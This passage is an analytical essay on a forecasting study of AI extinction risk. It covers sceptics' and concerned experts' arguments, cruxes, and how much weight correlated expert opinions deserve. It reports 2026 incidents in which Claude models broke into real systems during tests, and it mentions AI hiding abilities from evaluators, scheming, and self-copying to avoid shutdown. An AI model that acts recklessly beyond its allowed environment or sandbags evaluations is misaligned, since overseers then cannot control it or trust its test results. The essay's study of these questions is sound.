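Some sceptics also tied the danger to sentience. Flint wrote about "super-sentient" AI, and Gus called extinction "an ASI [artificial superintelligence] sentience risk". If sentience means having feelings, this is a mistake, since a system could make plans and carry them out without feeling anything. George Eliot's narrator imagined unconscious machines displacing humanity in 1879. But Gus added that "you might just call it independent agency". Gus was using a confusing word for agency, which the argument does require as part of Carlsmith's first premise.

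Eve made a more technical mistake. Eve posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, of the Russian technology company Yandex, which argued that instrumental convergence applies only to unlimited goals. On this view, an engineer would ask an AI for a lot of paperclips, soon and at limited cost, rather than as many as possible, and the reward for making more would level off. An AI with that goal might steal or evade taxes, but it would have no reason to take over the world.

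Wesley, a concerned participant, replied that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable decision-makers also covers agents with limited goals. Eve objected that their paper never mentions regularisation, the engineering technique behind Plakhov's argument. Wesley was right that the theorem can apply even though the paper doesn't use the word. But we can't infer from the theorem which goal an engineer's training will produce, or whether the resulting AI would kill everyone. Wesley conceded that the paper wasn't a general proof of AI risk. A reader who didn't know the theorem would have found it hard to tell who was right on each point.

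### Objections that specialists share

Philosophers and AI researchers have published arguments similar to many of the sceptics' other objections.

| Sceptics' objection | Similar published argument |
|---|---|
| Theory shows that an AI could seek power, but not that it is likely to | Thorstad separates the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents will pursue it |
| A superintelligence wouldn't devote itself to one narrow goal, which Blake called "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence" | Müller and Cannon argue that a system with general intelligence could question its goals |
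| An AI trained on human data would "grow up" with human values | Heylighen argues that language models learn values from human writing |
| Deception "exacts costs on the system" | Carlsmith argues that scheming takes extra reasoning, which could count against it in training |

These objections could still be wrong. Häggström has an answer to Müller and Cannon, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that a model can learn bad values as well as good ones from human writing. But if Thorstad can make an objection after years of studying the arguments, a superforecaster who makes the same objection hasn't necessarily misunderstood them.

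The sceptics didn't always reject the idea of dangerous goals, either. Gus put the chance that a superintelligence would seek human extinction at 15%. No sceptic's final estimate of catastrophe was above 2%, so Gus must have considered other steps unlikely too.

Some of the disagreement was about engineering. Kim, a sceptic, accepted that AI could help build better AI but doubted that this would make progress explode. Kim argued that books made it easier to write more books, and computer chips help people design better chips, but neither process has run out of control. Xander replied that companies could cheaply run millions of copies of a human-level AI researcher. Dean, another sceptic, thought that running millions of copies of GPT-4 constantly would take more than 10% of the data-centre chips sold in the previous year. Both sides understood the argument but disagreed about how quickly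 anyone could build the computers.

The sceptics' most common objection was that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Three of them called this their main disagreement with the concerned group. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics listed the steps needed for extinction and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the steps needed for survival. Suppose each list has five steps, each with a 50% chance. The sceptics' method then gives an extinction risk of about 3%, and the concerned group's gives about 97%. To choose between the lists, someone has to show which steps are necessary and how likely they are, and knowing the other side's list isn't enough to do that.

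Both sides also argued by counting possibilities. Blake complained that out of "nearly infinite AI futures", the concerned group found it much easier to imagine terrible ones than benign ones. Wesley told Blake that there were "loads of ways this could go" and that very few of them left humans alive. These arguments have the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming.

### What the concerned participants missed

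Concerned participants misread the sceptics too. In a call with Blake, Wesley compared AI progress to a car with a stuck accelerator and a driver who is still steering, where a naive forecaster expects no crash because there hasn't been one yet. Blake said that a crash wouldn't be surprising, but objected to the concerned group's confident prediction that it would happen between mile 1 and mile 1.1, a short stretch because a century is a very short part of human history.

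The groups' other forecasts suggest that timing was a large part of the disagreement.

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

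The sceptics gave a 30% chance to very bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and widespread misery. This suggests that they could imagine dangerous AI. They also expected AI that can do nearly all mental work by 2100 to take another 350 years to become the main force in the world, which needs explaining. They mentioned slow progress in robotics, slow adoption, and important tasks that would still need people. Those are reasons to expect a delay, but not obviously one of 350 years.

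Wesley also asked Blake why the world's complexity should save us, given that most random arrangements of the universe's atoms contain no people. But Blake was starting from today's world, where people would notice a threat and try to stop it, rather than choosing futures at random. Wesley admitted to attacking something of a straw man.

Still, Wesley had found a real problem in Blake's position. Blake thought that AI might become powerful enough to kill everyone and that adequate safeguards might not arrive in time, yet put the risk at only about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake might be reserving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of. Blake answered, "Maybe that's a fair characterization." If so, explaining the arguments further wouldn't have helped much, because Blake already accepted that the dangers were possible and doubted that anyone could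 foresee what would happen.

Sceptics had also stressed that people would respond to dangerous AI, and several concerned participants came to give this more weight. Three lowered their estimates because of the public and political response. One of the three knew a lot about AI but admitted that regulation hadn't really been part of their original model.

### What would change their minds

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely an event was by 2030 and how high they would put the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. The groups' initial estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.10%. The table shows some of the medians for these cruxes.

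| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment agree on a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI causes two large disasters, the second worse than the first | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
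| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

An agreed theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but leave the sceptics' median unchanged, even though seven of the ten sceptics who answered would lower their own estimates. Someone who starts at 0.1% has little room to go down. Experts chosen by the concerned side would also decide whether the solution counted, and each side trusted its own experts more.

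The sceptics' median would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR or a similar group showed that AI had dangerous abilities. METR tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The concerned group's median wouldn't change. Some of its members would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than expected, and others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem. If nobody found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group's median would fall to about 23%.

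The organisers expected this question to bring the two sides closer together than any other, but only by about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of that change would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if the finding was negative. A positive finding added little to the expected change because the sceptics thought it was very unlikely.

The rule about averages that limited Carlsmith's change of mind applies here too. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1%. One sceptic who noticed this problem thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They therefore multiplied it by ten, which still brought it to only 0.00001%.

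These answers are a rough guide at best. Concerned participants gave a median risk of 37%, assuming the event happened, when they spent about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a later version. The sceptics' preference for demonstrations also has a weakness, because a system that recognised it was being tested might hide its abilities.

### Did the 2026 break-ins count?

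Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four of the tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

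These incidents don't meet the test that would raise the sceptics' median to 1%. Evaluators would have to conclude that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire the resources they need and successfully resist being shut down in realistic conditions. Breaking into a computer could help with all three, but a model that can do that might still fail at them.

The incidents come closer to meeting the terms of another question, about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The organisers counted autonomous hacking as power-seeking. But the models in the 2026 incidents were already taking part in hacking tests, and a "yes" would also require an attempt to disable or destroy the system. Anthropic blamed poor security and faulty models, so it seems more likely to be planning repairs. Even a clear "yes" to this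 question would have raised the sceptics' median only to 0.20%.

Blake said in 2023 that it would be more worrying if an AI caused real physical harm while pursuing a harmless task, because this would suggest that the expected safeguards "weren't holding up as well as might be hoped". The 2026 incidents partly match that description. A basic safeguard meant to cut the models off from real systems failed, but a computer break-in isn't physical harm. Blake also thought that a limited warning might reduce the risk by alarming people.

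The two sides could therefore interpret the same incidents differently. A concerned participant could point out that the models used harmful means to complete a narrow task, much as the case for AI risk predicts. A sceptic could reply that a badly configured test went wrong and that the company investigated it and told the public. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that their questions have this problem, because people who expect AI to be dangerous will imagine a more alarming version of the same event than people who don't.

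The participants made their forecasts in 2023, and the institute published its update on AI timelines in June 2026. Anthropic disclosed the first of these incidents at the end of July, so neither shows whether the break-ins changed anyone's estimate. The institute could find out by asking the same 22 people again, and it already has a record of what they said would change their minds.

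## Whether experts' estimates are many judgments or one argument accepted many times

The sceptics' median estimate barely changed over eighty hours of discussion. They could still have raised their estimates simply because eleven people who knew a lot about AI thought the risk was far higher. That would have been deference, which means moving your estimate towards someone else's because of who they are rather than the reasons they give. How much deference a group deserves depends partly on whether its members judged the question separately. If 29 people each examined the case for AI risk and came to about 3%, that is much better evidence than if one person did and the other 28 took that person's word.

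### When a second opinion counts

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement gives a novice no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The same can be true of followers who sometimes disagree. Suppose expert X accepts a claim and expert Y then agrees. By Bayes's rule, the novice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by:

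chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false

If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right but only 50% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 1.8, so Y's agreement nearly doubles the odds.

Goldman describes two ways that one person, Y, can be more likely to agree with another, X, when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could reach the conclusion separately, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y could listen to X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and agree only after answering them. AI-risk experts who first met the arguments in Bostrom's work could still claim to be independent in the second way.

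The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that even a copied opinion can count as evidence. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains her argument with the example of a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives the other, which Chad copies. If Chad checked Beth's working first, his agreement is some evidence that she was right. Even if he only checked that she was good at logic, we learn that somebody else found her reliable. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, also denies that Goldman's principle holds in general.

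Barnett agrees that checking matters but points out that opinions can overlap even if nobody copies. Suppose millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person, Dawn, tells it from the way the chicken moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the chicken is equally likely to be either. The millions may never have met, but anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree, so their judgments count as one. Similarly, if a hundred researchers accept the same argument for AI risk and it contains a mistake that is hard to see, each of them may have missed it independently.

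### How many opinions a group is worth

Most groups fall somewhere between the guru's followers and complete strangers. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If n experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as good as the average of this many independent experts:

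effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains that Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with as much error as a group of correlated ones. The table applies the formula for this number to fifty experts and to the XPT's two groups.

| Correlation between errors | 29 AI experts | 50 experts | 89 superforecasters |
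|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 50 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' estimates is r, they count as at most 1 ÷ r independent experts, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a million experts count as only two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds.

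This affects how a reader might combine the XPT's two medians. If we average their log odds and weight each group by its size, the superforecasters get most of the weight and the result is about 0.6%. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the groups should get almost equal weight and the result is about 1.1%.

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors about AI risk are. The XPT's AI experts disagreed widely, but their disagreement can reveal only the errors they don't share. If a common mistake made all their estimates ten times too high, comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal it. Agreement is a poor guide too, because two people who judge independently and are each right five times in six will agree 72% of the time, mostly because both are usually right. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert panels' forecasts with what happened and found that agreement among the experts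 didn't predict how well a panel performed.

Independence could also justify a higher estimate than any expert gives. In an example from *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, one doctor sees only a scan and another only a blood test, and both say there is a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. A person who saw both results should probably be more than 90% sure. Suppose two AI experts each raised their estimate from 0.38% to 3%, based on independent pieces of evidence. Someone with both pieces should be at about 20%. If the two experts had seen the same evidence, the combined estimate would still be 3%.

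### If everything rested on one argument

Suppose that the whole disagreement is about whether one argument for AI risk is sound, and let c be the probability that it is. Then a person's estimate should be:

estimate = c × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − c) × (risk if it is not)

For illustration, let the risk be 20% if the argument is sound and 0.1% if it isn't.

| Probability that the argument is sound | Estimate of the risk |
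|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.38% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 14.6% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% |

On these figures, a reader who gives the argument only a 1.4% chance of being sound reaches the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Anyone with that estimate must therefore be almost 99% sure that the argument fails, which is a lot of confidence when philosophers still debate it. But someone at 3% is also about 85% sure that it fails. The gap in the XPT could therefore be between two groups who both think the argument is probably wrong.

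The probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that a sound argument implies a 20% risk. If it implied only a 5% risk, the superforecasters' median would correspond to a 5.7% chance that the argument is sound, and the experts' median to a 59% chance.

Now suppose a reader has studied the argument, given it a 1.4% chance, and then learns that the experts accept it. If the reader moved towards the experts' estimate just because of the argument, they would be counting it twice. The experts can still add something, because people who were better placed to find a mistake may have looked for one and failed. How far the reader should move depends on how much more likely the experts were to accept a sound argument than an unsound one:

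- If they were equally likely to accept either, the reader stays at 0.38%.
- If they were three times as likely to accept a sound one, the reader moves to about 0.9%.
- If they were twelve times as likely, the reader moves all the way to 3%.

Assume that each expert is three and a half times as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one. Two experts who judged separately would then be enough to bring the reader's estimate to 3%, but one expert and 49 others who adopted that expert's judgment would not.

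Some philosophers go further and say readers should let an expert's opinion replace their own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this treating the expert as an authority. Supporters of this view point out that we often do worse when we mix our own judgment with a more reliable person's. For example, when rats have to predict which light will flash, and it is green 75% of the time and red the rest, they learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only 75% of the time, so they are right about 63% of the time.

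This argument works only if the reader knows that the expert is more reliable, and the XPT's scored questions didn't show that AI experts are. Lackey adds that cult members could defer to the cult's teachings for the same reason, because the cult has shaped their sense of whom to trust. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisors. A reader who does this can learn from a specialist about AI training while rejecting the specialist's view of how governments would respond.

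### How people become experts on AI risk

Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI risk, 100 find it convincing, and those 100 become AI-risk researchers. A survey of the researchers would find unanimous agreement even if the case were wrong. It would be more useful to know that 900 students weren't convinced, but the survey would leave them out. The survey would also miss any researchers who later lost confidence in the case and moved to other work.

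The real selection is less extreme, but some clearly occurs. Carlsmith acknowledged selection among his own colleagues, and Field found most of the safety researchers through one fellowship. The organisers of the 2023 study recruited the concerned group by referral and chose both groups for their estimates, so the medians Rosenberg and colleagues reported can't show how common either view is among informed people.

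Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to win funding, and that a novice will find this hard to detect. Agreement within the field wouldn't reassure the novice, because everyone in it would have the same incentive.

AI-risk experts can be right even if they joined the field because its arguments had already convinced them. People also become cancer researchers because they already think cancer is important. But cancer researchers can cite trial results, whereas AI-risk experts often have to rely on the arguments that drew them in.

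### Whose change of mind would matter

Rosenberg and colleagues' participants also showed that they trusted their own peers. Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers measured how informative a question was by how much a participant could expect the answer to change their estimate. The concerned group's initial estimate was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%.

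| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold if superforecasters became worried. If alignment researchers became less worried, it wouldn't change, and only two of the nine sceptics who answered would lower their estimates. Gus, one of the sceptics, explained that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group gave superforecasters a much higher chance of becoming worried than the sceptics did, although most of the sceptics were superforecasters themselves.

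These answers could mean that people in each group follow their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind by people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign of new evidence, since those people would need a good reason to change. This seems fair, and good judges should change their minds together when somebody makes a real discovery.

But the two sides can't both be right about alignment researchers. If those researchers' changes of mind are good evidence about the risk, the sceptics are wrong to ignore them. If they aren't, the concerned group would cut its estimate by three quarters for a bad reason, and its eleven estimates would largely reflect the views of a few well-known people, much like those of the guru's followers.

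### What superforecasters share

Superforecasters' estimates may also rest on one shared argument. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust. No technology has wiped out humanity, so this method starts with a very low number. If that is the wrong starting point for AI, 89 superforecasters may all have made the same mistake.

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the pattern that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

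Superforecasters have one advantage here, because they were selected for accuracy, whatever they thought about AI. But this selection may also favour people who expect little change, since that expectation is often right over a year or two.

The XPT's scored questions offer some direct evidence of shared error. Taking the median of many forecasts removes errors only if some are too high and others too low. Both groups' medians underestimated AI progress, so errors on AI were probably correlated within each group and even between them.

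### Signs of separate judgment

The XPT's AI experts don't seem to have simply accepted the same argument. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. In the one-argument model, that range corresponds to giving the argument between less than a 1% chance and about a 60% chance. If many experts had simply accepted it, they would have given much higher estimates.

The concerned participants in the 2023 study also disagreed among themselves, with final estimates ranging from 2.4% to 55%. When the organisers asked them to suppose that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, six thought a catastrophe would be less likely and five thought it would be more likely. Some argued that such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others argued that it would be a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

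Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing neural networks before they began warning about them, so we can't explain their concern by saying worried people chose the field. They may have been influenced by the same arguments as everyone else, but they had reason to resist the conclusion and the knowledge to check some of the premises. Turner's and Garfinkel's later doubts show that insiders sometimes find fault with the arguments.

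Still, most of the concerned group's worry depended on what goals AI systems would have. Its median estimates were 12% for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, 3% for AI causing it unintentionally, and 0.5% for people causing it by misusing AI. If the arguments about goals failed, most of the 12% would probably disappear. The 0.5% for misuse doesn't depend on any of the three arguments, yet it alone is higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

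Other people accept much of the case and still give low estimates. The superforecasters whom Good Judgment labelled AI experts mostly expected alignment to be difficult, but they doubted that misaligned AI would do enormous damage or that people would fail to stop it, and they put the overall risk very low. The one-argument model can't represent this view, because in it a person either accepts or rejects the whole argument.

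The median of the 29 experts' estimates therefore seems to deserve more weight than one person's judgment, but far less than 29 independent judgments would.

### Using an expert median one premise at a time

Readers can defer to different people on different premises. They could start with the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's six premises and replace some of them with the medians of the 12 reviewers whom Open Philanthropy invited. The superforecasters' answers multiply to about 0.2%, which is lower than the 1% they gave when asked directly, but replacing answers this way still shows on which premises it matters whom readers defer to.

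| Premises on which the reader defers to the invited reviewers | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Alignment difficulty and high-impact failures | 0.5% |
| Alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment | 5.4% |

Deferring to the reviewers on alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, where knowledge of AI is most likely to help, raises the estimate about two and a half times. Deferring to them on disempowerment as well raises it another tenfold. So someone who adopts the reviewers' overall view is relying on them mostly to judge whether people could stop AI systems that had already done great damage, and AI specialists aren't obviously the best people to judge that.

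A policymaker could ask AI specialists for a probability on each premise and the main evidence behind it. If ten of them cite the same theorem, the policymaker should count them as little more than one opinion and ask someone to check the theorem. If one has trained models that became misaligned and another has tried to find hidden goals in models someone else trained, their agreement deserves more weight. Asking what each specialist believed before entering the field would also help, as would including people who studied the arguments and then went to work on something else.
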